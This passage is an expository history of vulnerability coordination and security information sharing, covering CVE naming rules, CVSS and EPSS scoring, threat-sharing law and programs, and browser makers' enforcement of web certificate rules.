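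CERT/CC tried the second course. When it coordinated by email, it had to relay every message between vendors, which is a nuisance with 3 vendors and nearly unworkable with 100. In 2020 it opened VINCE, a web platform where the finder, the vendors and the center's staff discuss a case together and see the same information. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse now uses VINCE for flaws found by AI. A shared discussion saves the coordinator's time and lets vendors help one another. But every participant sees all the confidential details at once, so the choice of whom to invite matters as much as before.

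### The suspension of Huawei

US government action led FIRST to reconsider who could be a member. In May 2019 the Commerce Department placed Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and network equipment, on a list of companies that need a license to receive American technology. FIRST, an American nonprofit corporation, suspended Huawei's membership in September, citing export rules. Its directors had concluded that they could not keep exchanging technical information with a listed company. Huawei's security team lost access to FIRST's private channels, although the company's equipment still carried traffic in many countries.

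Some of Huawei's competitors were also FIRST members and stood to gain from its absence, but nothing on the public record indicates that they asked for the suspension. FIRST is incorporated in the United States and had to follow US law, regardless of its neutrality or its members' votes and good faith. The suspension also hurt other members, because a team that discovers an attack on Huawei equipment needs to reach Huawei's engineers quickly, and FIRST existed to make that easy. The same trade dispute led the foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, to move its legal home from the United States to Switzerland, but FIRST did not move.

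## Common names and severity scores for flaws, 1999 to 2023

Organizations need common names for flaws to share news of them, and in the 1990s they had none. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, described this problem at their employer, MITRE, a not-for-profit company that gives the US government technical support. MITRE protected its network with products from several vendors, including scanners, which probe computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack. It wanted to combine the products' reports in one database, but each product had its own list of flaws and its own names for them.

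### One flaw, twelve names

*A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that 12 organizations were using in 1998 for a single flaw in phf, a phone-book program for websites. The flaw let a remote attacker run commands on the web server. Half of the names appear here.

| Organization | Its name for the phf flaw |
|---|---|
| AXENT, a security vendor | phf CGI allows remote command execution |
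| Bugtraq | PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family |
| CERIAS, at Purdue University | http_escshellcmd |
| CERT/CC | CA-96.06.cgi_example_code |
| DARPA | 0x00000025 = HTTP PHF attack |
| IBM's response service | ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1 |

An administrator who read about a flaw on Bugtraq could not quickly tell whether a scanner's warning was about the same flaw, or whether a CERT/CC advisory gave the fix for it.

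When Mann and Christey looked for flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, they could not establish how many there were. One scanner ran 13 checks, and its documentation linked all of them to the same six CERT advisories. One database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Someone had to read all the descriptions and match them by hand. Matching each of n lists to every other takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 66 for 12 lists. If each owner matches its list to one common list instead, only 12 comparisons are needed.

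### A list with almost nothing in it

Mann and Christey's proposed common list would give each known flaw a unique name and a description just long enough to distinguish it from the others. They deliberately left out everything else because each extra field would be something more to disagree about. They had learned this when they tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected. They could not find reliable information about every version and patch, and they also did not know exactly what was running on MITRE's own machines. They gave up, and doubted that a whole industry would agree on a question one company could not settle. Under their plan, each organization would keep its own details in whatever form it liked and attach them to the shared name.

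Their precedent was chemistry, where scientists agreed on names without first agreeing on a classification. Lavoisier and his colleagues published a plain list of the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table.

Linking databases through the list was less precise than comparing them directly. A CERT advisory might cover several flaws, so it would include a given entry but not be equivalent to it, and two linked databases might not match exactly. Mann and Christey accepted this because nobody was maintaining the direct comparisons.

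They also saw a political difficulty, because one of the most complete databases, X-Force, belonged to the vendor Internet Security Systems (ISS), whose copyright stopped others from distributing it. They thought that a consortium might build the common list, but that a single neutral authority might have to settle conflicts between competitors. MITRE took on that role and, as Christey pointed out in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), had no competing product to sell.

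### The editorial board and the first 321 entries

*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reports that MITRE had a draft list of 663 flaws by late April 1999. MITRE compiled it from a flaw database, six scanners, an intrusion detection system and a well-known hacker site. The draft immediately let MITRE compare products. One commercial tool covered 41 percent of the list and another 30 percent, while CERT's advisories covered 14 percent. The real coverage was probably lower, since the draft came partly from such tools. Much like the used-car buyers in Akerlof's example, buyers of security tools had struggled to judge what they were getting, and the list gave them a way to check.

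An editorial board first met in May 1999 to check the draft. Its members included competing vendors, academics, a representative of CERT/CC and Elias Levy of Bugtraq, so both sides of the dispute over secrecy were represented. MITRE moderated and published the board's discussions. A flaw entered as a candidate with a provisional number, such as CAN-1999-0067 for the phf flaw. Members could vote to accept, change or reject it. They could accept a flaw if its vendor had acknowledged it, or if they or someone they trusted had reproduced it. The moderator then announced a decision and allowed a few days for objections, after which CAN-1999-0067 became CVE-1999-0067.

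The list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, about half as many as the draft had. At the launch, staff from rival companies shared a booth at a security conference.

The two-stage numbering was a mistake. Whenever the board accepted a candidate, every product that used the old number had to change it, and a user who searched for one number might miss records that used the other. MITRE later gave each flaw a single permanent number and recorded its status separately.

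### Why the thin list spread

Vendors were skeptical at first. In October 1999 Marcus Ranum, whose company sold intrusion detection systems, wrote on a mailing list that CVE was "too basic" and that other vendors would probably wait and see. Doty (1999) of ISS replied in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* that CVE was a good start but would not soon replace ISS's own database. CVE had no information about operating systems, and users could not sort it to find, for example, all the high-risk flaws in file-transfer programs.

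Both men were right about what CVE lacked, but ISS could use it without replacing its own database. It added the CVE name to each record, and by early December, according to CVE Program (1999) news items, customers could use CVE names to select checks in the company's scanner. The number of products whose makers had declared that they would support CVE names rose from 15 in October 1999 to 81 in May 2002. These are MITRE's counts, and many of the declarations were promises of future support, but interest in CVE names was clearly growing.

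Three things seem to have helped CVE spread. First, supporting the names took vendors little effort, and each new product that used them made them more useful to the customers of all the others. Second, MITRE refused users' frequent requests to add risk ratings and instructions for fixes, partly because of the extra work and partly because it would then have been competing with companies that sold such information. Third, the US government was a large customer, and its standards institute, NIST, recommended that federal agencies buy products that supported CVE whenever possible. Because CVE had both a limited scope and government encouragement, it is unclear how widely it would have spread through its design alone. But X-Force offered each user far more, and its numbers never became the industry standard because its owner's competitors had no reason to adopt them.

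### What counts as one flaw

A list of names is only useful if two people looking at the same report would create the same number of entries. MITRE's first rules depended on details, such as which lines of code were at fault, that often came out only later, so it had to split or merge entries. By 2001 it had settled on rules that needed less information, and its *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) gives them in a more developed form. Bugs get separate identifiers if they differ in type or affect different versions. Otherwise they share one, even if they are in different programs within the same product.

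One of MITRE's examples has five bugs in one product. Some are buffer overflows, like the missing size check in the picture code. The others are SQL injections, where text that an attacker types into a form runs as a database command.

| Bug | Type | Version affected | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buffer overflow | 1.0 | First |
| 2 | Buffer overflow | 1.0 | First |
| 3 | SQL injection | 1.0 | Second |
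| 4 | SQL injection | 2.0 | Third |
| 5 | Buffer overflow | 2.0 | Fourth |

MITRE acknowledged that an analyst could reasonably have issued anywhere from one to five identifiers. It wanted different analysts to reach the same answer, even where that answer looked a little unnatural.

MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* changed the test again. Bugs get separate identifiers if they are "independently fixable", meaning that a programmer could fix one without fixing the others. Under this test the five bugs above would probably receive five identifiers instead of four. A rise in the number of CVE entries over the years is therefore partly due to changes in what counts as one vulnerability.

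The current rules apply the same idea to shared code. The missing check in the picture code gets one identifier, although three products contain that code. If the makers of those products had each written their own code and made the same mistake, there would be three identifiers. If the picture format were so badly designed that nobody could use it safely, there would again be one.

In 2002 MITRE excluded viruses from the CVE list, partly because they would have swamped it. It also generally excluded flaws in online services, because the provider could fix those on its own servers without customers doing anything. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) now forbid refusing an identifier solely because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system.

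### Letting vendors issue the numbers

Checking every report centrally did not scale. In the summer of 2000, ten organizations gave MITRE about 8,400 old records. MITRE discarded 2,500 that were duplicates or weren't flaws, sent 3,900 back for more information, set 1,100 aside for study, and turned the remaining 900 into 563 candidates. Meanwhile, 150 to 500 new reports were arriving every month.

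MITRE responded with numbering authorities, which are organizations allowed to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. In the early arrangement, MITRE gave each authority a block of unused numbers. A software maker could then put a number in its first public notice of a flaw without telling MITRE about the flaw in advance. This saved MITRE work and removed one party from the embargo. By 2024 there were more than 400 numbering authorities in 40 countries, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

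A vendor that becomes a numbering authority takes on the work of naming flaws, and in return it gets the first say over how the public list describes its own products. This is what Olson called a selective incentive, and it has drawn hundreds of companies into contributing to a list they could have used for free. It also creates a conflict of interest, since a vendor might prefer that a flaw in its product had no number.

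Under the rules, a vendor has a "right of first refusal", so others must give it the first opportunity to assign an identifier. But if the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses, or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root must have another authority assign an identifier within another 72 hours. A vendor can therefore delay the naming of a public flaw by about six days. Anyone may dispute a decision, and an authority that cannot decide whether something is a flaw should assign an identifier anyway.

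The protection is weaker while a flaw is secret. If the vendor denies that the flaw exists, the finder can enter a dispute process, but the 72-hour limits do not apply. The finder's best option is still to publish the flaw, as in the disclosure quarrels, because the limits then take effect.

### From a report to a scored record

The picture-code flaw can serve again to show how a record comes about under the current rules.

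1. If the code's maintainer is a numbering authority, it gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Here it is not, so CERT/CC reserves one, and the public list shows the number with no details.
2. Once the patches and notices are out, CERT/CC should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record has to name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw.
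3. The record usually reaches the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, within an hour.
4. NVD staff search for other public information, label the references and classify the type of flaw. They add a severity score if nobody has supplied one, and list the affected versions in a form that software can read. A second analyst checks the result.
5. The hospital's scanner compares that list with the software installed on the hospital's machines and raises an alert.

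NVD began in 1999 as a separate project, and the information it added supplied much of what Doty had found lacking in CVE. For years it aimed to add this information to every CVE record, but it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software.

The last step can fail because the hospital's scanner may not detect that the records system contains the picture code named in the record. Under the rules, a vendor that updates a faulty component should cite the component's existing identifier in its own notice. If the vendor says nothing, the hospital may have an accurate record of the flaw without knowing that it is exposed.

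### A common score

NVD's severity scores use CVSS, which was developed outside the CVE project. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advised the US president, began work on a common scoring method in July 2003, according to its *Summary of Report Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004). The council's vice chairman was the head of Cisco. Cisco says the designers of CVSS came from Cisco, eBay, ISS and the security company Qualys. FIRST took over maintaining CVSS in 2005.

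Companies that sold software and network equipment had helped design the system for scoring their own flaws, but they seem to have been more nervous than pleased. Gavin Reid, a Cisco employee who led the CVSS work at FIRST, spoke of "significant hurdles" to adoption in *Federal flaw database commits to grading system*, an article from December 2005. Some vendors worried that they would be liable if they gave a flaw a low score and attackers then used it in a costly attack. NVD's adoption of CVSS helped get around this problem, because a government team could publish scores without waiting for vendors to supply them.

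| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005 | First public formula, with seven base metrics |
| 2 | 2007 | New weights and a revised formula |
| 3.0 | 2015 | New metrics for user action and for damage beyond the flawed component |
| 3.1 | 2019 | Clearer instructions and a more exact rounding rule |
| 4.0 | 2023 | Expert rankings in place of the formula, and new labels for partial scores |

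### Working out a 9.8

The base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of who runs the software. An analyst rates the flaw on eight metrics, and the ratings form a short code called a vector. If a flaw lets anyone on the internet take full control of a system without logging in, its version 3.1 vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H.

| Part of the vector | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
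| AV:N | The attacker can be anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| UI:N | No user has to do anything | 0.85 |
| S:U | The damage stays within the flawed component's own sphere of control | None (selects the formula) |
| C:H | Serious loss of confidentiality | 0.56 |
| I:H | Serious loss of integrity, meaning the attacker can alter data | 0.56 |
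| A:H | Serious loss of availability, meaning the attacker can shut the system down | 0.56 |

With unchanged scope (S:U), the calculation in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* runs as follows.

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
2. Impact = 6.42 × combined loss = 5.87
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. Base score = impact + exploitability = 9.76, which rounds up to **9.8**

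The formula always rounds the score up to the next tenth, caps it at 10, and sets it to zero if there is no impact. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical" and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high".

If the damage can spread beyond the component (S:C), the impact formula becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)^15, and the final sum is multiplied by 1.08. The same flaw would then score 10.

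Small differences in circumstances change the score considerably. Suppose the messaging app opens pictures as soon as they arrive, the browser opens them only when the user visits a page, and the hospital records system opens them only when a clerk loads a saved file. If an attacker gains full control in each case, the formula gives 9.8 for the app, 8.8 for the browser and 7.8 for the records system, the product whose failure could hurt patients.

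### Severity is not risk

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at CERT/CC complained in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that the designers of CVSS had never justified its formula. An analyst rates a flaw with words such as "low" and "high", which only give an order, but the formula multiplies and adds them as though they were measured quantities. Nothing in the specification explained why the impact weight should be 6.42, or why one term should be raised to the 15th power.

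The other complaint was that people used severity as if it were risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and how much the particular organization would lose. Heartbleed let attackers read memory but not change anything, so the version 3.1 formula gives it 7.5. The same kind of leak in an obscure program with ten users would also get 7.5. Organizations still build rules on the scores. In the payment card industry, for instance, a merchant's system generally fails its security scan if it has a flaw that scores 4.0 or more.

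*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first complaint by explaining where the odd numbers came from. The group that maintains CVSS had sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, set a range of scores for each level, and then looked for an equation that put the flaws in the right ranges. The equation's coefficients were chosen to fit those ranges and have no meaning of their own. The group had not published the data it used, so nobody could repeat the exercise.

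Mell and colleagues therefore ran a new test. They took the 66 vectors that accounted for 90 percent of the flaws in NVD and asked 12 experts from the CVSS group to compare them. A voting procedure combined the experts' judgments into one ranking. Mell and colleagues then found the set of scores closest to the formula's that agreed with this ranking. The formula's scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

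The formula fairly summarizes its maintainers' opinions, and because Spring helped measure this, the finding carries some weight with critics. But the experts belonged to the group that wrote the formula, and most of the experts named as co-authors worked for companies whose products receive scores. The study also could not show that their opinions match the harm that flaws later cause.

FIRST had already conceded much of the second complaint. Its user guide for version 3.1, which appears in *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, advises users to supplement the base score with information about their own systems, and preferably to use a broader method of assessing risk. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the formula with 270 groups of similar vectors, which experts compared and ranked. The score now comes from a table, with small adjustments. The example flaw gets 9.3 instead of 9.8.

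Version 4.0 also introduced labels that show which metrics a score uses. A "CVSS-B" score uses only the base metrics, while a "CVSS-BTE" score also takes account of current threats and the user's own circumstances. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor scores a reasonable worst case and each customer then refines the score. This is sensible in principle, but it requires work from thousands of organizations, and a small hospital with two technicians will probably keep using the vendor's published score.

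### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Another response was to estimate the likelihood of attack directly. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) began as a research project, and FIRST has hosted it since 2020. It gives each CVE entry a probability, updated daily, that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model, trained on attacks that security companies have detected, calculates this probability from facts such as the age of the flaw, the vendor, and whether anyone has published working attack code. The companies' sensors record the flaw each attack targeted by its CVE identifier, so EPSS would hardly have been possible without the common names.

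FIRST compared the two systems on about 139,000 flaws that had CVSS version 3 scores at the start of October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors detected attacks on about 3,850 of them.

| What an organization decides to fix | Flaws to fix | Attacked within 30 days | Share of all attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 139,000 | 3,850 | 100% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,000 | 3,170 | 82% |
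| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,700 | 2,400 | 63% |

An organization that followed the CVSS rule would fix about 25 flaws for each one that attackers went on to use, compared with about 1.5 under the EPSS rule. Flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were over three times as likely to be attacked as the rest, but 57 percent of all flaws scored that high, so the rule hardly narrowed the work.

The 10 percent EPSS threshold is more efficient than the CVSS rule, but it missed about 1,400 flaws that were attacked, twice as many as the CVSS rule did. An organization that can patch almost everything may prefer the CVSS rule, while one that can fix only a few thousand flaws will do much better with EPSS. Lowering the EPSS threshold catches more attacked flaws but requires more patching.

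The comparison also favors EPSS somewhat, because the model was trained on the same kind of sensor data that FIRST used to judge it, and sensors detect broad, noisy campaigns better than a careful attack on a single target. CVSS was also never meant to predict attacks. Still, the gap is too large for these reservations alone to explain. FIRST released a new version of the EPSS model in March 2025, but the 2023 comparison is enough to show that a high severity score is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use in the next month.

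EPSS estimates the probability of an attack somewhere in the world, not on the reader's own network, and it does not measure how much damage the attack would do. It scores only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and a prompt injection that succeeds without any faulty code may never receive one.

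## Threat-data sharing and web certificate rules, 2005 to 2026

Vendors help write the CVE list partly because they want the first say over how it describes their products. Companies have no such incentive to share news of an attack. A bank that tells its competitors how intruders got in helps them protect themselves but risks embarrassment and lawsuits. The US government has mostly relied on goodwill to overcome this reluctance, while a group of security companies requires its members to share threat data. Companies that issue web certificates face stricter discipline, because browser makers can put a careless issuer out of business.

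### Why firms take more than they give

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of vital systems such as banks, power grids and telephone networks to set up private centers for exchanging news of attacks. Most of the resulting information sharing and analysis centers serve a single industry. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999. Its members pay dues and can report attacks anonymously, but those that never report anything still receive the others' warnings.

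*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents an economic model of this problem. A firm's protection depends on its own spending and, if other firms share what they learn, on part of theirs. A simplified version has two firms that would each lose 10 with no protection. Protection costs 1 per unit and works as effort did in the example of Varian's model, so a firm stops buying when it has 2.30 units. When one firm shares what it learns, the other gets half the benefit of the first firm's spending.

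| What the firms do | A spends | B spends | Protection each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Both share | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.30 |
| B shares and A only takes | 1.15 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Both firms save money if both share, but A saves even more if it keeps quiet while B shares. B then learns nothing from A and has to buy more protection, and A receives half the benefit of that larger effort. If B keeps quiet, A gains nothing by sharing. B faces the same choice, so both are likely to keep quiet, which is the outcome in the first row. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms will underinvest in security unless something rewards sharing or punishes withholding. The example leaves out embarrassment and lawsuits, which make firms less willing to share, and the trust that builds among people who deal with one another for years, which makes them more willing.

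### The 2015 sharing law

Congress addressed the lawsuits with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law), which allows companies to exchange information about attacks and defenses with one another and with the government. The law protects companies that share from antitrust claims and some other legal liability, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Sharing also does not waive legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice (Fein, 2026). In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law's definition of threat information includes software flaws, so the law matters to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

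The law reduces firms' legal risk from sharing threat data but does not reward them for it, and Congress meant participation to be voluntary. By Gordon and colleagues' reasoning, a firm protected from every lawsuit would still do better by using others' data without sharing its own.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched the free Automated Indicator Sharing program in March 2016 to put the law into practice. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or of someone sending fraudulent email.

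1. A company signs the terms of use and connects a server to its security equipment.
2. When the company detects a fraudulent email, it can send the sender's address to CISA in a standard format that machines can read.
3. CISA's analysts remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat.
4. CISA sends the indicator to the other participants, whose equipment can then block the address.

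Government agencies supply most of the indicators. Some come from classified sources, and analysts remove the secret details from those first.

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) audits the program every two years. Most of these figures come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The 2016 indicator count comes from its 2020 report, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*.

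| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Few participants contributed data even as the program grew. The 2020 audit found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. By June 2019 the number had reached ten, four of them federal, according to Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020). This low rate of sharing is roughly what Gordon and colleagues' model predicts, though the auditors also found practical obstacles. Some participants had incompatible file formats, and some wanted training in how to send data back. CISA had no dedicated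 staff for the program, whose manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

The data were also not very useful. Of the 17 participants the auditors asked, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. A hospital's technicians can't tell from an internet address alone whether it is safe to block, since harmless websites may share it. Removing secrets from classified indicators can make this worse, because the background often stays classified. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality. Participants that receive poor data have less reason to improve it by contributing their own.

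The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the 2024 audit of the program's collapse. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. They also noted that CISA had stopped promoting the program in May 2022 without explanation. One major organization had discovered the program only through its own research. But annual figures show that participation had already halved by 2021, so the pause in promotion cannot explain most of the decline.

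The fall in indicators has a clearer cause. One federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its system. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. DHS OIG warned against relying so heavily on one partner. The program had come to resemble Olson's privileged group because it depended on one large member.

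The audits also contain some evidence in the program's favor. In 2025, ten private participants told the auditors that it was useful, but the auditors had asked 135 participants, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. A joint review by several departments' inspectors general found sharing under the law adequate, though with barriers, according to an article on Mondaq. The review judged whether agencies did what the law required, and they could have done so even if few companies took part. The program costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant it had in 2024. That would be good value if the data prevented even a few serious break-ins, but the audits do not show whether it did.

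### The law expires, repeatedly

The 2015 sharing law had a ten-year limit and expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the Data Protection Report (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until a spending law signed on February 3 extended it to September 30, 2026. The extension was retroactive (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), so it covered companies that had shared data during the gaps, though they could not have known at the time that it would.

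In early September 2026 the House approved another short extension of the law, to December 11 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Thirty-five business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill contained one, but the Senate version did not. On December 8 the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that included yet another extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

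The law has support in both parties and from the Trump administration. The obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He would accept one only with a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of CISA, the agency, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Paul's chairmanship ends when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

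The lapses are a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Sharing continued during the 2025 gap, although companies had to reassess their legal risks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. The longest gap lasted only six weeks, and most companies probably expected Congress to revive the law, so a permanent expiry could do more damage. Still, the indicator program was already shrinking while the law was fully in force, so legal protection alone was not enough to keep companies taking part.

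### Paying with data

The Cyber Threat Alliance asks its members to share threat data. Four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, formed it in 2014. It became an independent nonprofit in 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined and Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, took charge.

At first, each member had to contribute 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. Samples that were already on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, did not count. The alliance later built a platform that scores submissions automatically and awards more points for data with context, such as the stage of an attack at which an indicator appeared. Members that fall short of a weekly minimum number of points can lose access to the other members' data.

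This rule removes the temptation in Gordon and colleagues' model. If A withholds its data, it no longer gets B's and must spend 2.30 on its own protection, whereas it spends 1.53 if it contributes. Members still have an incentive to contribute with as little effort as possible. They can meet a quota based on volume by sending thousands of trivial variations of the same malicious program. Awarding points for context makes this harder, but the scoring software can more easily check that a field is filled in than that the information is useful.

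In 2015 the alliance's members pooled their records of CryptoWall, a program that locks victims' files and demands a ransom, and published about 4,000 samples along with an estimate that it had caused $325 million in damage. In 2018 Cisco's researchers found VPNFilter, malicious software on at least 500,000 routers and storage devices, mostly in homes and small offices. They told other members before announcing it so that competitors could protect their own customers. These cases show that rivals will cooperate on a serious threat, but they are examples the members chose to publicize, and Cisco might have warned its competitors without any quota.

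The arrangement suits companies that already collect data on attacks as part of their business. A small hospital with two technicians could not earn enough points to join, though it benefits if its security supplier is a member. An alliance open to everyone would have to lower the requirement for such organizations or accept that many of them would contribute nothing.

### Rules for web certificates

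When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digitally signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. The issuer is supposed to check that the applicant controls the address before signing. The browser accepts the certificate if the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers kept by the maker of the browser or operating system, so the system is only as secure as its weakest issuer. The site's owner chooses and pays the issuer, but the site's visitors suffer if the issuer is careless, which is the mismatch Anderson described.

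In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one for Google's sites to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and it was bankrupt within a month.

The CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005, writes common rules for web certificates. Its members are certificate issuers (also called certificate authorities) and browser makers. A proposal passes if two-thirds of voting issuers and more than half of voting browser makers support it. The forum's minimum requirements for ordinary web certificates took effect in 2012. They specify, for example, how an issuer must check an applicant and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate.

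The forum cannot punish anyone. Each major browser maker requires issuers to follow the forum's rules and pass regular audits, and decides for itself whether to keep trusting them. Outsiders can help catch mistakes through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google developed after the DigiNotar affair. Chrome now rejects new certificates that do not appear in these logs, so anyone can look up the certificates issued for an address.

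### Symantec and Entrust

In September 2015 Google noticed in the logs that a company owned by Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own web addresses without permission. Symantec said its staff had created them for testing. It dismissed some employees, then found many more test certificates after outsiders questioned its first count. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch of improper certificates. That March, Google's engineers said Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that checked applicants on its behalf, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and said 127 certificates had been wrongly issued. Google was counting certificates whose checks nobody could rely on, so the two figures measure different things.

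In 2015, Symantec had issued about 30 percent of all valid web certificates. Removing it at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Google phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates between April and October 2018. In August 2017, before the phase-out began, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 percent in DigiCert.

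Entrust's mistakes were more technical. In March 2024, about 26,000 of its certificates turned out to lack a required link to the company's policies. The rules required Entrust to cancel them within five days, but it argued that the omission was harmless and that canceling them would disrupt customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple took similar action. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so customers had time to switch. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

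The best defense of ending a business over a missing link that endangered nobody is that browser makers cannot watch an issuer check its applicants, so they have to judge its care by the errors they can see. Kumar, Wang, Hyder and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, tested certificates automatically against the rules and found that issuers making such errors were more likely to show other signs of mismanagement. They also found that errors had fallen sharply since 2012, to 0.02 percent of certificates in 2017. The rules and their enforcement probably deserve part of the credit, but a handful of large issuers accounted for most of the improvement, and automation helped. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer that opened in 2015 and grew very quickly, creates its certificates entirely by software.

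### Do browser makers have too much power?

A dispute over how long certificates should last shows that browser makers have more power in the forum than certificate issuers. Shorter lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key, but make site owners replace certificates more often. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because about two-thirds of the voting issuers opposed it. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla followed. Issuers had to comply, since few customers would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone.

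In 2025 Apple proposed reducing the limit on certificate lifetimes in stages, to 47 days by March 2029. This time 25 issuers voted in favor, none voted against and five abstained. Some issuers may have been persuaded, and those that sell tools for replacing certificates automatically stood to gain. Issuers also knew that voting no might make no difference. Website owners have no vote, though they do much of the extra work.

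Google has a further conflict of interest because it also issues certificates. It announced its own issuing business, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, two months before proposing sanctions on Symantec. Mozilla, which does not issue certificates, also investigated Symantec and agreed that the old certificates had to be phased out. That weakens the suspicion that Google was only attacking a competitor, though Mozilla gets most of its income from Google in return for making Google the default search engine in Firefox. The evidence against Symantec was also public, so anyone could check it.

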